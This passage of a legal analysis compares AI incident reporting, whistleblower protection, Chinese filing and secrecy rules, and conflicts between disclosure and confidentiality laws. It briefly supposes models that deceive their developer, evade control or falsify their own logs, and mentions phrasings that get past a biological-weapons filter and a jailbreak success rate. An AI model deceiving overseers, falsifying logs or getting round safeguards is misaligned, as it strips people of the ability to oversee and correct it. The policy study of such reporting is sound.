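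California's list of documents that officials may pass on is also narrow. It includes incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries of internal risk, so the provision does not authorize the office to forward a worrying summary even to the Governor. This may be an oversight. If a developer reports that a model it uses internally might evade control, the office responsible for emergencies would probably want expert help judging the claim.

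New York's office may send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Before passing on a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, whereas New York's may consider those risks but don't have to. A developer worried about leaks therefore has more reason to worry about its New York filing, which officials could lawfully share more widely and with less scrutiny.

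The bill does not define "governmental entities", so the phrase could cover another state or the European AI Office. However, the next part of the provision exempts any report that the New York office sends to another governmental entity from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which binds only New York's own state and local bodies. This suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of those bodies, but it doesn't exclude other recipients. New York's exemption could not protect a copy held by the federal government or California. A federal agency, for instance, would have to rely on federal exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

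New York's exemption for internal-risk summaries appears to contain a drafting error. Section 1422(6), in the bill as printed on 8 January 2026, exempts reports of assessments of risk from internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422(2). New York's drafters probably copied California's text, where the reference is correct because the duty appears among the publication duties. They moved the duty to the next section and seem not to have updated the reference.

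A journalist could argue that the exemption covers nothing, since section 1421 requires no such report, and New York courts read exemptions from disclosure narrowly. The state could answer persuasively that section 1421 requires developers to adopt a framework for assessing risk from internal use, so the assessments are made under that section even if the summaries are sent under another. The bill also requires a way to submit the summaries "confidentially", and a court would hesitate to leave that word without effect. The general exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger life would protect much of the detail anyway. The chapter that Governor Hochul signed in March is the controlling text. Legislators could remove any remaining doubt by correcting the section number.

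The states will inform the public about incidents mainly through anonymised annual reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce one each year from 1 January 2027, and the state's Attorney General must produce another on reports made by employees. New York's annual reports begin a year later. None of these reports may include information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

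Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are so few large developers. If California reported one case of a model deceiving its developer in 2026, readers would look for a company that had mentioned such behaviour in a system card. California could avoid this by publishing only the total number of incidents, but the public would then learn almost nothing about what went wrong. New York may be able to publish more. Its report must anonymise information about incidents, but it must also include any other information that its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office does not have to hide the developer's name in that other information.

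### Reports from employees

An employee can tell an authority what a developer has left out of its official reports. SB 53 bars all frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or forbidding those disclosures by contract. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act.

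Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The ban on retaliation protects staff at small frontier companies as well as large ones, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the law as applying to "large developers". Only developers that the statute defines as large must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

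The law protects disclosures to only four kinds of recipient:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists, outside evaluators and the public are not on the list of recipients. Disclosures that qualify are strongly protected, because once an employee shows that one contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

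The statute treats the theft of model weights inconsistently. Its employment provisions define a critical safety incident to include theft that causes loss of property, even if nobody is injured, so a security engineer who guards the weights can be a covered employee. Yet the developer need not report a theft that injures nobody. The engineer is protected only if they believe that the theft created a catastrophic risk or that the company broke the Act.

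Critics argue that SB 53 protects too few people. San Francisco Public Press wrote that many insiders who had spoken out about AI companies could have been disciplined or fired under the law, either because of their job titles or because they caught a problem before it caused harm. The criticism about job titles is sound, but the one about timing is overstated, because an employee can report a danger before any harm occurs if the danger is serious enough.

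That threshold excludes many dangers. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model fosters emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. The harm to each user might be severe, but it would probably not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover substantial and specific dangers to public health more generally. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with three other Republicans and three Democrats.

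Employees outside SB 53's definition have some protection under general employment law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or within the company, as Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* explains. The engineer in that case sued xAI in June 2026. The section also covers reports of SB 53 violations.

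Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not threaten 50 people, so on this point an engineer in New York may have better protection than one in California, despite California's special law for AI.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect those who go public, for example if authorities fail to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. The Code says that a healthy company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risk, but only as an example of good practice. The Code's chairs recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, and the Commission opened one in November 2025. It is less clear whether the directive would protect an engineer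 who works for an American company in San Francisco.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the list of protected recipients matters. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them after an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

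The researchers described their work differently. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly say what information the three had mishandled.

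The published accounts do not establish who is right, and both sides could be partly right. An employee could break an information policy while trying to help an investigation, and a company could enforce that policy more harshly because the information was embarrassing. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

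SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. Their jobs may well make them covered employees, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR, a private nonprofit, or to employees of other companies. If the three had also raised a catastrophic risk with their managers, that internal complaint could be protected, and OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed them anyway. Neither side's account in ABC News mentions a report to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

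The researchers said they feared that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, would discourage others from speaking freely. Whatever OpenAI's motives, an employee who is unsure what can be shared with METR may now say less. METR's access is one of the main ways outsiders check what developers report about themselves. A legislature could reduce the risk by protecting disclosures to evaluators the developer has appointed, while still letting companies punish employees who leak secrets to rivals.

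### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand information that the state laws do not require developers to report. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later in October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

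The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can open an investigation without a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. It could ask for every internal message about the Hugging Face intrusion, and it can obtain the documents behind a company's summaries. If a developer told customers that its filter blocked all dangerous requests, the FTC could demand the test results and find the four phrasings that still got past the filter.

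Documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena are generally exempt from federal public-records requests, and the agency may share them with other law enforcement bodies that agree to keep them confidential. It cannot withhold them from Congress on the grounds that they are confidential. If the FTC sues a developer, it will normally have to describe the alleged deception in a public complaint, so a summary of the findings could become public even if the court seals the details.

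## China's filing rules and limits on sending information abroad

Chinese officials test a public chatbot before it launches, whereas American and European officials receive most reports at launch or later. The developer must give the Cyberspace Administration of China a safety assessment and test accounts for the model. The public learns little more than that the service passed. No Chinese AI rule requires the developer to publish its test results, and several other laws can prohibit publishing certain information or sending it abroad.

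### From application to filing number

The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore use a powerful model in-house for months without filing anything. Article 17 requires filing for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. This test has no precise limit, but it easily covers a general chatbot.

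A company in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot needs to make two filings. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains both step by step.

The first filing covers the algorithm and goes through a national website. The company registers itself, then submits a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts.

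The second filing covers the model and works much more like a licence application:

1. The company gets the form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration.
2. It assesses the model and submits the assessment report with its test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules, user agreement and privacy policy.
3. It gives officials test accounts, some with the company's additional content filters and some without.
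4. Provincial officials review the documents and run their own safety tests. If the model fails, the company changes the model or the documents and tries again.
5. National officials repeat the document review and carry out a technical one. They either issue a filing number or send the company back to the start.

The unfiltered accounts are valuable because officials could use them to compare what the model in the biological example does on its own with what gets past the filter. California's and New York's offices have no comparable access, and the European Commission would have to demand it.

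A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office and does not have to submit a security assessment report.

Foreign companies, including American ones, can also have filing duties in China. Beijing's authorities recommended a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant that uses Douyin's Skylark model, and national authorities then approved it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). In November 2026, a headline on the business newspaper Yicai's website reported that Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for tablets and laptops.

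After launch, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

### What the assessment must contain

The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it directly to filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

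The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health or privacy;
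- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

The main tests check training data and the model's answers. The 90% pass rate is in the standard's main text, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content |
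| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Software checks the model's answers | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a separate bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

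The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail.

The 90% rate applies to the model's original output, before any separate filter changes it, so a developer can't rely on a keyword list to bring a badly trained model up to that rate. The developer must still keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and refresh the test questions monthly. It must also repeat its own assessment after an important update to the model.

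The standard may be less strict in practice than these numbers make it look. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding measures, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

### Content risks and catastrophic risks

A model can pass the Chinese assessment and still pose a catastrophic risk in the American sense, because the standard measures how often a model produces forbidden content, not how much it could help someone cause mass casualties.

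The 31 risks include no separate category for biological weapons. A developer might put questions about them under harm to physical or mental health, which requires at least 20 questions. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would then contain about ten of them, and the model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and still score 99%.

The developer could write far more than 20. The standard's minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves at least 870 for the developer to distribute as it likes. Provincial officials may also ask their own questions about weapons. But the standard does not require an experiment like the one in the biological example, or tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself or evade its developer's control. Its security checks look for hidden backdoors in the model and for attacks through user input.

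The February 2024 technical document on which the drafters based the 2025 standard came closer to the American concerns. It told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass rate for these risks. The standard itself has no equivalent passage.

Newer Chinese frameworks address the subject again, mostly as guidance. In September 2025, the standards committee behind GB/T 45654 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and the loss of human control over AI. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published a voluntary framework that is much more like an American developer's framework.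 It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

Binding rules in this area have developed more slowly. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risk but does not require developers to run any specific test. Rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. They address dangers such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

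The regulator's enforcement also seems to focus on content. According to Merits & Tree, the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal information.

### What the public can see

The Cyberspace Administration regularly publishes lists of services that have completed filing. Each entry gives the model's name, the company that filed it, the territory and the number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*.

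The lists have grown quickly. At the end of March 2025 they included 346 services, among them DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). The total had reached 748 by the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps and functions registered locally. In the notice, the agency also tells providers to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page.

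The algorithm filing makes a little more public, including the algorithm's basic principles, operation and purpose. Under the national standard, providers should also tell users about a service's limitations and summarise the models it uses. None of this includes test results, so a user can find out that a chatbot passed, but not whether it scored 91% or 99%, or which questions it got wrong. The lists don't show failures either, so the public would not learn that officials had rejected a model three times before approving it.

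Article 19 of the Interim Measures bars officials and others involved in assessments from leaking state secrets, trade secrets or personal information that they learn in their work. The Open Government Information Regulations let citizens request documents from Chinese agencies. An agency must withhold a company's trade secrets if releasing them would harm the company, unless the company consents or the agency decides that secrecy would seriously damage the public interest.

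These rules apply to officials, and the Interim Measures do not prohibit a developer from posting its own assessment report online. A developer that keeps its scores private therefore usually does so by choice. The government would have to rely on another law to forbid publication.

### Laws that can forbid disclosure

Several Chinese laws restrict what a company may reveal, but few of them clearly apply to ordinary AI test results.

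| Rule | What it restricts | Does it cover AI test results? |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Disclosing classified matters | Only if an authorised body has classified them or they derive from classified work |
| Work-secret provision of the same law | Disclosing sensitive, unclassified official information | Perhaps the officials' copy; probably not the developer's |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval | Plainly, whatever the results are |
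| Data-export rules | Sending "important data" abroad without a security assessment | Only if the authorities have identified them as important |
| Vulnerability rules of 2021 | Publishing unpatched software flaws or sending undisclosed ones abroad | Plainly for flaws a model finds in other software; perhaps for ways around its own safeguards |
| Criminal Law, Article 111 | Illegally giving state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations | Perhaps |

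#### State secrets and work secrets

For an alarming result to become a state secret, a body with classification powers must assign it one of three levels and decide how long it stays secret, normally for at most 10, 20 or 30 years, according to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's current classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), require the body to base its decision on official lists of secret matters. A private developer usually has no power to classify its own findings.

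The law is still hard for a developer to apply. State secrets can concern science and technology, and officials share the lists of what is secret only with those they consider relevant, so a company may be unable to check whether a type of result is listed. Data can also become secret when combined, so a database showing the weaknesses of all 1,245 filed services could plausibly be classified, though one chatbot's score might be harmless.

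Secrecy rules apply most clearly to government work. If a military laboratory supplied classified questions for the biological test, results that revealed those questions would normally be classified at the same level. The developer could not then publish them or send them abroad without following the state's secrecy procedures, and serious breaches are crimes.

The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets" into the law. These are matters that state bodies, or organisations handling state secrets, produce or obtain while performing their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns that the law does not clearly define the term. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* reads the provision as aimed at government agencies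 and related entities, not businesses in general.

Geopolitechs' reading fits the text better. The Cyberspace Administration's notes on a model could be work secrets, but a developer that ran the biological test itself did not get the result by performing an official function. The developer should be more careful with anything officials told it during the filing, such as the results of tests the officials ran. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* similarly advises multinational companies to consider the law when they deal with agencies and enterprises that have access to state secrets.

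Article 111 of the Criminal Law is less predictable. It punishes people who illegally provide foreign organisations with state secrets or "intelligence". The Supreme People's Court has defined "intelligence" as matters that concern national security and interests and either are not yet public or should not be made public under the relevant rules. An unpublished finding that a Chinese model can disable power grids might fit that definition even if nobody had classified it, but an average score on discrimination questions almost certainly would not.

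#### Data for foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the rule that most clearly applies to AI findings. Organisations and individuals in China may not give a foreign judicial or law enforcement body any data stored in China unless the competent Chinese authority approves. The rule covers any content, from a harmless average to a dangerous prompt. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious.

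It is harder to tell which foreign bodies count. California's Attorney General is a law enforcement body by any definition. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot impose penalties under SB 53, so a developer could argue that the office falls outside the article. That argument is weaker for the European AI Office, which receives routine reports but also helps the Commission investigate and fine companies.

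Article 36 does not mention publication. A developer that posts a result on its website has arguably not provided it to a foreign authority, even if a California investigator later reads it. The article also does not apply to test records stored only outside China.

China's data-export rules apply to transfers abroad regardless of recipient. A company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. That could include a detailed account of a model's ability to design pathogens. Since March 2024, however, a company has had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told it to or have publicly identified the data as important. Without either, this rule does not normally prevent a developer from sending its test results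 abroad.

Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to keep results private, but doesn't require them to. New provisions, in force since 1 June 2026, extend protection to data and algorithms (Mok 2026, *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets*). The provisions help a developer stop others from revealing its secrets.

#### Software vulnerabilities

The 2021 vulnerability rules could affect AI findings more often than the State Secrets Law does, because models have become good at finding flaws in software. The rules apply to anyone in China who discovers or collects security flaws in software or hardware. They generally bar these people from publishing information about a flaw before the product's maker has provided a fix, unless the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security have organised an assessment. Nobody may share information about an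 undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or individual other than the maker.

If a Chinese developer's model finds a security flaw in a German company's accounting software during a test, the developer may tell that company about it, but not a foreign evaluator or regulator. The developer could still publish the general finding that its model can find serious flaws in business software, because the restriction applies to information about the flaw itself.

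The rules, which predate ChatGPT, are less clear about a model's own weaknesses. They do not specify whether a phrasing that gets past the biological filter is a vulnerability in a software product or merely an example of the model behaving badly. If it is a vulnerability, the developer must report it to the industry ministry within two days and might be unable to share the phrasing with foreign safety researchers until it has published or fixed the problem.

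The ministry takes early reporting seriously. In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software library, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber-threat information because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

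#### Incident reports

Since 1 November 2025, China's cybersecurity incident rules have required most network operators to report serious incidents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. The operator must send a fuller analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

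If hackers stole a frontier model's weights from a Chinese developer and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have to report the theft within four hours, since weights can be worth far more than 5 million yuan. California would not require a report. But a model that falsified its own logs without damaging any system would probably not meet the Chinese definition of an incident, while California's definition could cover it.

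Reports under these rules are confidential, but the rules do not bar the developer from talking about the incident. The vulnerability rules would, however, restrict any part of a public account that revealed an unpatched flaw.

### What Chinese developers publish voluntarily

Chinese developers have published some unflattering safety results, which suggests that the secrecy laws don't prevent the publication of ordinary findings. In its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek said its separate risk-control system raised the level considerably, but anyone who downloads the model and runs it without that system gets only the moderate level.

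Moonshot's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model compared how well the model and several Chinese rivals resisted harmful requests, including attempts to wear down a refusal over a long conversation. Such tests measure whether a model refuses, not how much it could help a novice build a weapon if it complied.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used its framework to test models from several countries for dangerous capabilities and found that none crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Because the laboratory is state-backed, its report shows that such findings can appear in China with official support, though it does not replace a report from each developer before each launch.

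Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing by simulated attackers and greater openness about safety measures. Despite signing, DeepSeek failed the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so people abroad can test the models and find weaknesses that Chinese law cannot then keep secret. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre has an interest in American models looking better, but other laboratories can download the same weights and check the DeepSeek figure.

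### The unfinished national AI law

China still has no comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

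Three days later the national legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them, although the committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Life-cycle standards could extend testing to models not yet offered to the public, which the Interim Measures exempt. The planning agency did not mention publishing test results in its statement, as Caixin reported it. If the new law only adds tests to the existing filing system, Chinese officials will learn more about dangerous capabilities, but the public will still see only a name and a filing number.

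## When one law orders disclosure and another forbids it

Most publication duties and secrecy rules can coexist, because they bind different people or cover different layers of a finding. A developer has to break one law only when both rules bind it and cover the same layer. That could happen in four places.

| Possible conflict | Text that orders disclosure | Text that restricts it | Can a developer obey both? |
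|---|---|---|---|
| EU confidentiality and US publication | SB 53: large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and "the results of those assessments" | AI Act, Article 78: officials and their experts keep confidential what they obtain in their work | Yes |
| Chinese secrecy and Californian publication | The same duty in SB 53 | State Secrets Law: nobody may disclose classified matters | Usually, but not if China has classified the headline |
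| US government tests and state publication | The same duty in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A secrecy clause in a federal agreement, or federal classification | Yes in California; in New York, only if a redaction ground covers the finding |
| US export controls and European access | Commission regulation: access may include "access to source code, access to model weights" | US export rules: no export of controlled technology without any licence it requires | Yes, unless the developer needs a licence and cannot get one |

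### European confidentiality and American publication

Article 78 binds officials and the experts they appoint, so a developer that has given the AI Office its biological test results can still publish them in California. The experts face no conflict either, because SB 53 does not require outside evaluators to publish anything.

The European Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations and proceedings restricts developers in one situation. A developer that the Commission accuses of breaking the AI Act may use documents from the case file only for that case and related proceedings. If the developer learned from the file that the Commission's expert had found a fifth phrasing that gets past the biological filter, it could not reprint the expert's report in a Californian transparency report. SB 53 would not require it to, because the law covers only assessments made under the developer's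 own framework.

Read literally, the restriction would also stop the developer from using the report to fix its filter. The Commission could avoid that absurd result by telling the developer about the weakness separately.

### Chinese secrecy and Californian publication

Suppose a company in Hangzhou meets SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and offers its new model in California. It must publish a summary of its test results by the time it deploys the model. If no Chinese authority has classified the results, and they reveal no unpatched software flaw, it can normally publish the summary without breaking Chinese law.

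The developer would be in a much worse position if a Chinese military laboratory had supplied the questions for the biological test and the authorities had classified everything about the test, including the main result, that the model doubled the volunteers' scores. SB 53 does not allow redactions on the ground of foreign law, and its public-safety ground would probably not cover that result. If the test was part of the assessments under the developer's framework, the developer could not obey both laws.

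It might avoid the conflict by running a separate civilian test with different questions and leaving the military test out of its framework. But if the same staff reused the laboratory's methods, Chinese authorities could treat the civilian results as derived from classified work. And if the military test found a serious danger, publishing only a reassuring civilian result could mislead readers, which SB 53 also forbids.

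Reporting to officials can be harder than publishing. Read literally, China's Data Security Law would let the developer post an unclassified average score on its website but require it to get permission before emailing the same score to California's Attorney General.

The penalties give a company more reason to keep a finding secret than to disclose it. California can fine the company at most $1 million per violation, whereas an employee who reveals Chinese state secrets can go to prison.

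### Findings from US government tests

American developers can face a similar problem at home. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre will test the models in classified environments.

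In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) added a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

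The order makes this access subject to "nondisclosure requirements" but does not specify who must keep what secret. The phrase appears in a list with intellectual-property protection and insider risk, so it is probably meant mainly to stop officials from leaking developers' secrets. Such a requirement would bind the agency and leave the developer free to publish. A conflict arises only if the developer has also promised to stay silent, or if the government has classified the result.

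Outsiders cannot check which promises developers have made. The White House finished the framework for voluntary testing by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

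The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, help assess the models. That would give the government a second opinion, but the public would still not see the results.

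A test in a classified environment does not automatically produce a classified result. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer that runs a biological test itself, using its own questions, can normally publish the result even if a government laboratory has found the same thing in secret.

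Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private person worked it out independently. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer could probably publish the general finding that its model gives real help with nuclear weapons, but the model's answers might be restricted as soon as they are generated.

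### California's exception for federal contracts

SB 53 gives way to a federal body's contract with a frontier developer only where the two strictly conflict. The California Legislature did not define this test. The most natural meaning is that the developer cannot obey both the statute and the contract, so the effect depends on what the contract forbids:

- If it protects only the government's test questions, the developer can leave them out of its summary and obey both.
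- If it forbids the developer to reveal any result of the government's tests, SB 53 gives way for those results. The developer must still summarise its own tests.
- If it allows publication with the agency's consent, the developer should arguably ask for consent before it relies on the exception.
- If it says nothing about publication, there is no conflict.

Some agreements may belong in the last group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, earlier agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency. This does not necessarily mean that they forbade publication.

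The exception also requires a contract. Agencies sometimes cooperate with companies under memoranda of understanding that neither side can enforce. A developer relying on one would struggle to show that SB 53 conflicts with the terms of a contract. When the framework for cooperation is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is binding.

The exception could be abused because it does not require a good reason for the secrecy. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could ask a friendly agency for a broad confidentiality clause, perhaps one that also covered its own related tests. The agency would have to agree, which is some protection. A better safeguard would be to limit the exception to information that the agency has determined, in writing, would harm national security if published.

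New York's RAISE Act has no such exception. Under the New York State Senate's text, the Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. From January 2027, a developer that relies on a federal contract to withhold a result in California may therefore have to publish the same result in New York.

Whether a developer can redact a secret result depends on why it is secret. If the government has classified it, disclosure is usually a federal crime, and the developer can redact the result to comply with federal law. If only a contract forbids disclosure, the developer must show that redaction is necessary for national security or another permitted purpose. If it can't, it has to break either the contract or the Act.

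The developer could argue that federal law overrides New York's duty. SB 53 expressly yields to federal law. The RAISE Act does not mention the subject, but the US Constitution places valid federal law above state law regardless. A contract is not a federal law, but it can have a similar effect. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a helicopter maker could escape state liability for a design the military had approved, because the state's rule would conflict with a federal interest. A court might be less willing to protect a voluntary testing agreement, especially if the developer had asked for the secrecy clause.

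Many findings from government tests create no conflict between disclosure and confidentiality laws, because neither California nor New York requires a developer to summarize tests that fall outside its own framework.

### When the AI Office asks for the same finding

The European Commission can demand information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act and fine it for refusing. If the Commission asked for the full results of a classified American test, the developer could not lawfully hand them over without the US government's permission. The Code of Practice would let a signatory redact a classified result from its Model Report, but Article 91 has no equivalent exception for foreign secrecy laws. An ordinary confidentiality clause gives a signatory even less protection, because a contract is not a national security law.

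The US government could send the result itself, since its 2007 agreement with the EU on exchanging classified information covers the Commission. If the US refuses, the AI Office can run its own test. Dangerous capabilities are properties of the model, so European experts with enough access could discover that it helps novices with biological weapons without seeing the American report covered by the secrecy order.

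### Export controls and European access

That solution depends on European experts getting access to the model, which American export controls could prevent. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain technology to certain countries. They also cover releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so letting a Belgian expert read controlled files in San Francisco could require a licence, just as letting the expert download them in Brussels could.

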